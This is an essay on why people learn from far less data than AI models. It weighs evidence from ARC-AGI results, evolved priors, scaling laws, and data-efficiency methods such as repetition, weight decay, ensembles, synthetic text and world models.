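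The ARC-AGI tests measure something close to learning efficiency. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out each puzzle's rule from a few examples of coloured grids. OpenAI's model o3 scored 3% on it, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025). ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that people could solve all of the games when the test came out, while frontier models scored under 1%.

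Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. It also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes these results from ARC Prize. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many moves a player needs compared with people, so the best models now seem to learn small, self-contained games about as quickly as a person does. However, developers could have trained on similar games in those eight months, which would make the test games less new to the models than they look.

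Language models need a lot of training data before they can learn from instructions and examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models this way, but found that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning to emerge. They cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is roughly 6 to 25 times as much language as a person gets by adulthood, and children can learn a new word from a few uses long before they grow up.

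A model also loses what it learns in context when the session ends, unless someone supplies it again. To give a model a lasting skill, developers usually train it further, and this still takes far more data than a person needs. Patel says that each new professional skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write examples and grading rules. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. During reinforcement learning, the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, where a student might make one or two. These attempts mostly add to the compute required, since the model generates them itself, but the experts' examples are data in the ordinary sense.

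### A range for each comparison

The size of the gap depends on what the learner has to learn and what counts as data:

| Comparison | Model's data ÷ human's data | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Language by adulthood | 40,000 to 500,000 | 15 to 100 trillion tokens for the model, 200 to 400 million for the person |
| Recognising correct grammar | 1 to 100 | 100 million words or a billion with repeats, against 100 million for a 13-year-old or 10 million for a toddler |
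| Language and all the senses | 1/15 to 1,000 | Optic-nerve estimate or Patel's token count |
| Driving, practice only | 300,000 to 17 million | Waymo's or Tesla's mileage |
| Driving, with earlier experience | 70 to 4,000 | Waymo's or Tesla's mileage |
| A new game, after pretraining | About 1 | Best ARC-AGI-3 result |

The language row has the most reliable counts, but it leaves out whatever a person learns without words. Even if that were worth a hundred times as much as the language, the gap would still be between 400-fold and 5,000-fold, a range that includes Dean's figure of a thousand.

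## What evolution builds into the human learner

Counts of the words a child hears start at birth, but a newborn's brain already has a structure that an untrained neural network lacks. Some people therefore object that evolution did the brain's pretraining over hundreds of millions of years, and that a child only fine-tunes the result.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a version of this case in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). A colt walks within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, and that training a neural network has to supply what animals get from both evolution and learning. Humans fit this argument less well, because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Our distant ancestors also didn't write software, so whatever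 evolution contributes to a programmer's training must be fairly general.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so holds at most 2 bits, which limits the genome to 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. Recording which of 10^11 neurons a synapse connects to takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits, not counting the synapse's strength.

| | Bits | Multiple of the genome |
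|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 6 × 10^9 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters at 8 bits each | 1.3 × 10^13 | 2,000 |
| Wiring of 10^14 synapses | 3.7 × 10^15 | 600,000 |

Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the real shortfall is larger. Zador and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) both estimate it at six orders of magnitude or more.

The genome therefore can't store anything like trained weights, but it can store rules for growing a network. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size, and the cortex seems to repeat similar circuits many times. Genes can also specify how synapses change with activity and what the animal finds rewarding. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compares what genes specify to the settings and loss functions that engineers choose before training, and concludes that a person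 must still learn the equivalent of the parameters during their life.

That conclusion is a little hasty, because a short rule can generate a network that already does something useful. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a small network, the "genome", to generate the weights of a larger one that reads handwritten digits. The genome had about 2,000 parameters, 322 times fewer than the network it generated. That network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% after full training. With a genome 1,038 times smaller than the network, it still got 79% right.

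*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result on two other tasks, where the generated networks did as well as directly trained ones and were far more compressible. But these compressions are far smaller than the 600,000-fold compression that the brain's wiring would need.

More importantly, the head start didn't make the networks learn faster. When Shuvaev and colleagues repeated the experiment with colour photographs, the generated network started at 76% and then improved exactly as fast as an ordinary network that had reached 76% by training. An inherited head start may explain how a spider builds webs, but it doesn't explain how a person learns new things from so little data.

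### A game without the usual cues

Measuring what people bring to a new task is easier than finding out where they got it. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, and takes a key to a door. They then changed the game's appearance or controls to remove cues that people rely on. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

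| Version | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for the dangers | 6.1 |
| Decoy blocks everywhere, hiding which ones are objects | 7.7 |
| Empty space textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 |
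| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 |
| Screen rotated, so that things fall sideways | About 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden at once | About 20 |

In the last version, players died about 40 times on average, up from 3.3, and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, which suggests that 20 minutes understates the difficulty.

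Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning program on a smaller version of the game. People finished it in about 3,000 actions, while the program took about 4 million. With new textures that hid what the objects were and how to use them, people took 6,500 actions and the program still took about 4 million. That cuts the gap from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If hiding every visual cue slowed people down elevenfold, as it did in the larger game, the gap would still be about 120-fold. Prior knowledge also accounts for some of that remaining gap, since the players still knew about gravity, arrow keys and what games are like.

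Evolution can't have supplied all of this knowledge, since nobody is born knowing that keys open doors. Infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and start to group things by similarity at three to five months, but can't tell a walkable step from a cliff until about 18 months. Removing the expectations that appear earliest also hurt players' performance most. This fits the idea that evolution supplied those expectations, but infants could also have learned them, since a two-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking at things.

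### A program that expects objects and agents

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tried the reverse experiment and gave a machine human-like expectations. Their program, EMPA, has built-in assumptions that a game consists of different kinds of objects, that some move by themselves or chase others, and that things happen when objects touch. It searches for the set of rules that best explains what it has seen so far, and deliberately causes collisions whose results are still unknown.

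These assumptions greatly narrow the search. With ten kinds of object, EMPA can describe more than 3.6 × 10^37 games, but identifying one of them takes only about 125 bits of information. If each observation ruled out half of the remaining games, 125 observations would be enough.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, scoring each player on how many levels it won and how quickly. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games, and did better than people on about two-thirds of the 90. DDQN, a standard reinforcement learning program without these assumptions, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

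EMPA has two advantages in this comparison. It receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to interpret an image. It also describes its guesses in the same language the researchers used to write the games, so its assumptions fit the games almost perfectly. The assumptions weren't enough by themselves, because a version of EMPA that explored at random failed about as often as DDQN.

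Still, much of what looks like fast learning in people could be prior knowledge that a machine can also have. Tsividis and colleagues attribute this knowledge to evolution, development and culture, and leave open how much comes from each. It may not have to come from evolution. The language models that now do well on ARC-AGI-3 started from random weights, so they must have acquired during training whatever expectations they use.

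Patel makes a related argument that evolution isn't the whole explanation. If pretraining only helped a model catch up with what evolution gives a child, a pretrained model should learn a new profession about as easily as an educated person does, but it doesn't.

### Rewards that switch on in sequence

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research, thinks evolution's most important contribution may have been a set of goals for learning. AI developers usually train models to minimise something mathematically simple, such as the error in predicting the next token. In an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone suggested that the brain may use many loss and reward functions, which differ between regions and switch on at different stages of development. Together they would act as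 a curriculum, for example by getting a baby to make eye contact and then to communicate, so that it can learn from other people.

Evolution never encountered podcasts or famous scientists, so it is not obvious how genes could reward anything abstract. Marblestone borrows an answer from Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a Steering Subsystem, which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus and runs on innate circuits, and a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts with little knowledge. Suppose the genes wire a circuit that makes a person flinch when something small and dark skitters towards them. Part of the Learning Subsystem then learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens, using everything the person knows. Because this predictor has access to concepts as well as raw sights, it will also respond when somebody says there is a spider on the person's back.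 The genes only had to specify the flinch and the predictor. Shame at annoying an important person could work the same way.

Such a system would easily fit in the genome. Patel compared a reward function to a single line of computer code. A thousand lines of 100 characters each would take up 100 kilobytes, about 1/7,500 of the genome.

Marblestone calls the proposal a personal hunch, and the evidence for it is suggestive at best. Surveys of the mouse brain have found many more distinct types of cell in the steering regions than in the cortex, which makes sense if genes have to wire the steering circuits one by one. But those regions also control functions such as breathing and hunger, so they might need many cell types even if none of them helped the animal to learn.

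Much of Byrnes's work is about the brain's rewards, but he seems to doubt that they explain much of the gap in learning efficiency. He attributes most of the gap to an undiscovered learning method that plans inside a learned model of the world.

### Curiosity in Atari games

Experiments with Atari games let us compare the effect of a reward with the effect of a learning method. In some of these games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player may have to make hundreds of moves before scoring a point, so a program that learns only from the score has nothing to go on. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, added a reward for novelty:

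total reward = game reward + β × novelty reward

The novelty reward is high when the screen looks different from what the program saw earlier in the same attempt. It can be up to five times higher if the screen is also unlike anything from previous attempts. Agent57 learns 32 ways of playing, each with its own β, and favours those that are scoring well. It was the first program to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games.

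However, it needed as many as 78 billion frames to do so, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) kept the novelty reward but changed how the program learns, for instance by training all 32 ways of playing on every experience. The new version needed 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play.

The novelty reward helped make the hardest games learnable, while a better learning method cut the experience required by a factor of 200. This gives some support to Byrnes's view, although a single reward for novelty captures very little of what Marblestone has in mind. Even 75 days is a lot of practice, since people usually become competent at this sort of game within minutes.

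### What engineers can copy, and what it costs

A curiosity bonus takes little code, but the program may use a lot of experience exploring novelties that turn out to be useless. Other rewards and assumptions take more work to design and can mislead the learner when they don't fit. Dubey and colleagues showed that assumptions can mislead people too, using a small game with a princess and some hidden rewards. The players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much as the players.

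In meta-learning, an outer process searches for a good way of learning by trying out different ones, and an inner process uses each of them to learn something. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) imitates the genome by searching for simple rules that adapt a large network, rather than for the network's weights. The only sure way to test a learning method is to let it learn. If each test took one human lifetime of computation, 10^24 FLOP, a million tests would take 10^30 FLOP, about a thousand times as much as training GPT-6 Astra. Shorter tests need less computation, but they may select methods that are only good at learning easy things quickly.

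AI developers can also pass on all of a network's weights to the next model, which no animal can do with its brain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights hold as much data as 2,000 human genomes, and copying them costs almost nothing. But if an estimate of the next model's training compute leaves out the training that produced those weights, the model will look like a far more efficient learner than it is.

Inherited weights can also hinder learning. Shuvaev and colleagues found that a network with weights generated for reading digits was somewhat slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothes. When the task changed from photographs to house numbers, inheriting the first two layers helped, but inheriting the last two did harm. The first two layers helped more when they were compressed through the small "genome" than when they were copied directly, which fits Zador's suggestion that a narrow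 bottleneck favours rules useful for many tasks.

### Whether to charge the brain for evolution

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes Cotra's derivation of her estimate that evolution's search took 10^41 FLOP. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one was about as simple as a nematode worm, whose brain performs 10^4 FLOP/s. These assumptions give 10^25 FLOP/s for all the animals together, and 10^41 FLOP over the whole period.

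Sempere objects that rerunning evolution would require simulating the world as well as the brains. The video game *Minecraft* needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. At that rate, one world shared by all the animals would add almost nothing to the total compute, but a separate world for each animal would raise it by nearly 8 orders of magnitude.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt instead start from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. They convert it into FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body, and get upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP respectively. Both are draft figures that depend on the uncertain estimate of the brain's speed, but they are within an order of magnitude of Cotra's.

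If 10^41 FLOP were counted as part of the brain's learning, the comparison with AI would reverse, and GPT-6 Astra, at 10^27 FLOP, would be 14 orders of magnitude more efficient than a person. Even divided equally among the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived, the total would still come to 10^30 FLOP each.

An estimate of the ceiling on AI software shouldn't include evolution's compute, because that compute went into finding a learning method, and the ceiling depends only on the compute needed to use one. Estimates of AI training compute leave out the lab's earlier experiments for the same reason. Evolution's total might be evidence of how hard the search will be for engineers, but it is probably weak evidence. The total comes to more than 10^31 FLOP for each of the 6 × 10^9 bits in the genome, and an engineer who understands a problem can search far more efficiently.

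The contents of the genome belong in the comparison, because a program that learned as efficiently as a person would need some equivalent of them, at most 750 megabytes. If developers can write that equivalent, or find it once and reuse it, they could close the whole gap in training compute. Some of the gap will remain if every new system has to learn the equivalent from data.

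## Whether larger models and longer training close the data gap

Larger networks usually need less data to reach the same loss. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times as large as those models and about 60 times as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Perhaps people learn from so few words simply because their brains are big, and models with 10 to 100 times as many parameters would be just as data-efficient.

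### The saving from an infinitely large model

The Chinchilla scaling law offers a way to check this. It adds a loss of A/N^α for limited model size N to a loss of B/D^β for limited training data D. In a compute-optimal model, shifting compute between size and data no longer lowers the total loss, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The size term is then β/α times the data term, and the two terms sum to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

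Now let N grow without limit. The size term vanishes, so the data term can grow to fill the whole sum without changing the loss. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that does this:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give a saving of 8.5 times, and the corrected ones give 7.1. Patel rounds it to about 10. A, B and E have dropped out, so the saving is the same for a small compute-optimal model as for a huge one. More realistic increases in size save less:

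| Parameters | Data saving (original constants) | Data saving (corrected constants) | Training compute (corrected constants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.9 times as much |
| 100 times as many | 6.0-fold | 5.3-fold | 19 times as much |
| Infinitely many | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold | Infinite |

A model with 20 times as many parameters, which is Patel's figure for the brain, would need about a quarter of the data, but the gap in language data is at least 40,000-fold.

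The limit of 7 to 10 times applies only to compute-optimal models, and developers often train smaller models on more data. If only DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters count, the corrected formula predicts that a model with 170 billion parameters could reach the same loss with 11 times less data (3 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion) and less training compute. An infinitely large model would need 77 times less data. If all 1.6 trillion parameters count, DeepSeek's model is already close to compute-optimal, and an infinitely large one would need only about 8 times less data. The formula describes networks that use every parameter on every token, which DeepSeek's model doesn't do, so the actual figure is probably between 8 and 77.

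So part of the data gap comes from a choice to save runtime compute. But even a 77-fold reduction in data would leave DeepSeek-V4-Pro needing about 1,000 times as many words as a person. By the same formula, an infinitely large network trained on a person's 4 × 10^8 tokens would only match a compute-optimal model with 120 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on 3 billion tokens. Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve.

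### Whether the formula still applies

One objection is that nobody knows what the curve looks like that far out. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models with at most 16 billion parameters, all trained in much the same way. A compute-optimal model has about one parameter for every 20 training tokens. A brain has about 240,000 synapses for every token of language it takes in, so its ratio of synapses to tokens is nearly 5 million times the model's ratio of parameters to tokens.

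The formula is inaccurate when data are scarce. It adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that cutting the data from 400 million tokens to 100 million will raise the loss by the same amount at every model size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the cut raised the loss more in the larger ones. They propose a law in which size and data interact, and it fits much better.

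This is good evidence against trusting the formula, but it doesn't support the size hypothesis. If a shortage of data hurts large models more, extra parameters help less when data are short, and the true saving from infinite size may be below 7-fold for this kind of training. For the size hypothesis to hold, a training method would have to get more out of the extra parameters.

Loss may also be the wrong thing to hold fixed. Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far more capable. People are therefore not an exception to the Chinchilla law, which describes next-token loss and doesn't explain how people can be so capable while predicting so poorly.

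### Repeating the same text

The simplest way to get more from a fixed amount of text is to train on it for several epochs, or full passes. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repetition helps, but with diminishing returns. Researchers often cite it for the rule that repeating text for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens by comparing each run on repeated text with runs on fresh text. In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about five epochs at ordinary training lengths, and after about ten when the models trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

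In separate four-epoch runs on a billion unique tokens, each repeated token was worth, on average, 0.81 of a fresh token for a model with 59 million parameters and 0.59 for one with a billion. Four epochs were therefore as good as 3.4 billion fresh tokens for the small model and 2.8 billion for the large one. Repetition thus reduced the unique data needed by a factor of about three, using four times the compute of a single pass over the billion tokens.

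Larger models tolerate less repetition. With the amount of unique text fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. In Chai and Xiong's fit, the extra loss from repetition is roughly proportional to (R − 1)N/U, where R is the number of epochs, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens, so doubling the model's size doubles the extra loss. For 500 million unique tokens, they predict the lowest loss from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. Beyond that, more compute raises the predicted loss, however a developer divides it between size and epochs.

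This result would nearly rule out the size hypothesis if it held for every way of training, but Chai and Xiong deliberately used the same training recipe throughout.

### Stronger regularization and several models at once

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With standard settings, they ran into the same problem. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted, meaning it learned chance patterns in its training text that don't recur elsewhere.

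Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay is a form of regularization, meaning that it discourages overfitting. It shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every training step, which makes details harder to memorize. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much text.

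Loss now kept falling as models grew, following 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions of parameters. The exponent of 1.02 is three times as high as Chinchilla's, so loss falls faster with size but also levels off sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters, or seven per token, making the model larger could lower the loss by only about 0.04. Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large model would raise the data saving from 2.09 to 2.29 times.

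Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, called ensembling, improved results further. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the one predicted for a single infinitely large model. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each were 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe, and extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models raises that to 5.17 times. One theory is that a single network tends to learn only one of several useful features in the data, while separately trained networks learn different ones.

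If each of the five models makes 16 passes over the 200 million tokens, as their rule of thumb for ensembles suggests, training all five takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. A compute-optimal run on the same tokens would take about a ten-thousandth of that.

Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, can reduce the compute needed to get the benefit of the ensemble. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text together, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of the generated and real text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and needed an eighth of the compute to run. Even distilling a single 300-million-parameter model into another of the same size produced a better model than the original, as long as the training mixture included real text.

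Their most impressive result is in mathematics. Starting from an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they trained an ensemble of eight on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. It averaged 40.6, against 39.2 for a model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens. They put the improvement in data efficiency at 17.5 times, but some of it came from replacing poor default settings. Using a smaller batch size and repeating the data raised a single model's average score from 30.6 to 35.8.

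The main experiments covered 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Over that range, the factors by which data needs fell appeared to stay constant. Nobody knows whether this continues to 33 trillion tokens, about 20,000 times the top of that range.

### A contest with unlimited compute

NanoGPT Slowrun is a contest to reach the lowest loss using 100 million tokens of web text and any amount of compute. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. This tenfold gain in data efficiency came within weeks of the contest's start, and later methods have reached about 13-fold. The ensemble again requires a lot of compute. A single pass through the text takes about 10^19 FLOP, over 30 times the total for a compute-optimal run on a billion fresh tokens,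 and the models make many passes.

Researchers are still finding smaller improvements. Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict the next token both from intact text and from text with random words hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much data, but it roughly doubled the compute per training step.

Experiments by Xu and colleagues also show that a weak baseline can easily exaggerate data savings. Earlier researchers had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, did better than ordinary models when data was scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with the usual weight decay, getting a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for an ordinary model. With much stronger weight decay, the loss was 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the ordinary model, so diffusion no longer had an advantage.

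### Training on text and patterns that nobody wrote

A model can also generate more training text from the text it already has. Ordinary training treats each document separately, so it makes little direct use of what different documents have in common. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of web documents for pairs on similar subjects, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write one document of a pair when given the other. They then used the model to produce new documents on related themes from the whole collection. For example, it produced an essay on espresso machines from a personal guide to coffee shops in San Diego.

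Starting with 10 billion unique tokens, researchers generated another 75 billion and trained a model on the mixture, using 200 billion tokens in total, counting repeats. It answered 50.0% of test questions correctly, up from 47.7% for a model trained only on repeats of the real text. A model trained on 200 billion unique tokens scored 53.2%, so the generated text provided 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real data. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, that is equivalent to having about 3.5 times as much real data.

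The results were more mixed in a larger experiment, with 50 billion unique tokens and a trillion in total. On questions, the generated text delivered 48% of the benefit that the comparison model got from having more unique tokens. But that model had only about ten times as many, so the equivalent saving in data is about 3-fold. On predicting ordinary web text, the share of the benefit fell from about half in the smaller experiment to a sixth. These results suggest the method may help less in larger training runs.

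By the usual formulas, generating the text adds only about 12% to the training compute in the smaller experiment and 4% in the larger one. But searching 60 million documents for similar ones took up to 155 million processor-hours. The search also relied on an existing model trained on other text, so the data weren't strictly limited to the collection. In the smaller experiment, doubling the model to 6 billion parameters, with no generated text, raised the score by 2.7 points, slightly more than the 2.3 from the whole procedure.

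Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, started with data that contained no words. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each step according to a rule about their neighbours. Lee and colleagues used small random neural networks as the rules and discarded grids whose patterns were too simple. To predict what a grid will do next, a language model has to infer the rule from earlier steps.

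Researchers trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of these patterns before training them on ordinary text. The models then reached the baseline's final loss 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, including the time spent on the patterns. Starting with ten times as many tokens of ordinary text instead helped less. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. This suggests that the models had learned a general way to infer rules from context.

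This saving is small, but it comes with less training compute instead of more. On one collection of educational web pages, the speedup grew with model size, from 1.3 times at 1.6 billion parameters to 1.6 times at 3 billion. The gain on reasoning tests was modest. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

### Gwern's proposal

Gwern thinks these experiments are too cautious. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words. The network should be deep and use all its parameters on every token, and the text should be as varied as possible, with anything repetitive removed.

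Gwern's proposal is unusual in its learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. He would raise it very high, lower it, and repeat the cycle many times. The idea is that ordinary training settles on the nearest solution that works, which is mostly a collection of memorized facts and shortcuts. Large steps would move the network away from that solution before it gets stuck there, and its many parameters would give it room to find a more general one. Like people, the network would remember little of what it read.

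The main precedent is grokking, in which a small network trained on an arithmetic task first memorizes the examples and fails on new ones, then gets new ones right after much more training. Strong weight decay makes this more likely. But researchers have shown grokking mostly on toy problems, and Gwern knows of essentially no work on training language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on using cyclical learning rates in large ones.

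The proposal fits Kim and colleagues' finding that heavy regularization helps. But they also found that the gains from enlarging a single model were nearly exhausted at seven parameters per token. This counts against the proposal unless the high learning rates change how much a network can do with extra parameters, as Gwern expects.

Training a network with 100 trillion parameters on 100 million words wouldn't take an unreasonable amount of computation. One pass over the data takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, so twelve passes would take about 10^24, which matches the standard estimate for a human brain over a lifetime. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because the method needs many small steps in sequence and a large cluster of chips can't do each step much faster. The network might also seem to be failing until late in training, and tests of common knowledge wouldn't show its strengths.

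Gwern suggests trying the idea on arithmetic first. Researchers would keep only the hardest problems, perhaps one in a thousand, and look for a training schedule that makes performance on them improve faster with scale. This is a sensible test because a steeper scaling curve would help far more at frontier scale than another constant-factor improvement.

### How much of the gap these methods have closed

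The savings below use different baselines, so they don't simply multiply.

| Method | Parameters | Unique tokens | Data saving | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four epochs (Chai and Xiong) | 59 million to 1 billion | 1 billion | About 3-fold | 4 times a single pass |
| Strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 2.1-fold | About 1,000 times a compute-optimal run on the same text |
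| The same, with five models (Kim and colleagues) | 7 billion in total | 200 million | 3.75-fold | About 10,000 times a compute-optimal run on the same text |
| Slowrun ensemble (Q Labs) | 18 billion in total | 100 million | 10-fold | Over 30 times a compute-optimal run on 1 billion tokens, for each pass |
| Damaged inputs (Xu and colleagues) | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 200 to 400 million | 1.3-fold | About twice as much per step |
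| Generated documents (Yang and colleagues) | 3 billion | 10 to 50 billion | Roughly 3- to 3.5-fold | 4 to 12% more for writing, plus a large search |
| Cellular automata (Lee and colleagues) | 400 million to 3 billion | Up to 98 billion | 1.3- to 1.6-fold | Less in total |

Kim and colleagues' baseline already repeats its text as many times as is useful, so their 3.75-fold saving comes on top of the roughly 3-fold saving from repetition. The combined saving is about 11-fold, or 1 OOM, close to the Slowrun result. Multiplying by the best figures for generated documents, damaged inputs and cellular automata would bring the total to about 80-fold, or 1.9 OOMs. This total is optimistic, because nobody has combined all these methods and some probably overlap. For instance, training on generated documents is itself a kind of distillation.

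The gap in language data is 4.6 to 5.7 OOMs. Small experiments have closed about 1 OOM of it, and nearly 2 might close if all the methods worked together, which would leave roughly 3 to 4. If Jeff Dean's thousandfold estimate is the fair comparison, the same methods would close between a third and two-thirds of the gap.

None of these experiments used as much computation per word as a brain does. The five-model ensemble used about 7 × 10^11 FLOP for each unique token, compared with about 2 × 10^15 for a person. Training on 200 million tokens at the person's rate would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

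## World models, replay and other features of human learning

A language model in pretraining takes in whatever comes next. People also imagine what would happen if they acted differently, go over old experiences, look for what they don't know, and keep learning all their lives. Their brains probably adjust synapses by a different rule from the one engineers use to train models. Any of these differences could explain part of why people need less data, and researchers have tried to build a version of each.

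### Practising inside a world model

A world model predicts what will happen after an action. A program can learn with one in a loop:

1. It acts in the real environment and records the results.
2. It trains the world model to predict those results.
3. It starts from a recorded situation, picks an action, and has the world model predict the next situation and any reward. Repeating this many times produces an imagined trajectory.
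4. It updates its policy (its way of choosing actions) to favour the actions that led to high predicted rewards, then returns to the first step.

SimPLe, an early system for Atari games, collected 6,400 real frames in each cycle and then trained on 16,000 trajectories simulated by its world model. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), SimPLe did 2.1 times as well as a leading program without a world model after the same 100,000 steps of real play.

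People can imagine the results of their actions, but neuroscientists disagree about how brains use such predictions. When an animal pauses in a maze, brain cells that normally fire at particular places sometimes fire in sequence, as if the animal were running along a path. Some studies find more of these sequences for paths the animal is about to take, which suggests planning. In others, the sequences don't match the animal's preferences. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* presents a model that reproduces many of the findings by strengthening and reorganising memories, without any planning.

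*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the most ambitious test in a video game. Its system, Dreamer 4, has 2 billion parameters and learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players. It learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally to improve by trial and error inside its world model. It never practised in the real game. The goal was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

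Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 attempts, each an hour long. It made an iron pickaxe, which a player needs to mine diamonds, in 29%. An agent that only imitated the players, but started from a general vision-language model, made the pickaxe in 11%. An older OpenAI agent learned from 270,000 hours of video, about 100 times as much as Dreamer 4, and rarely got further than making sticks.

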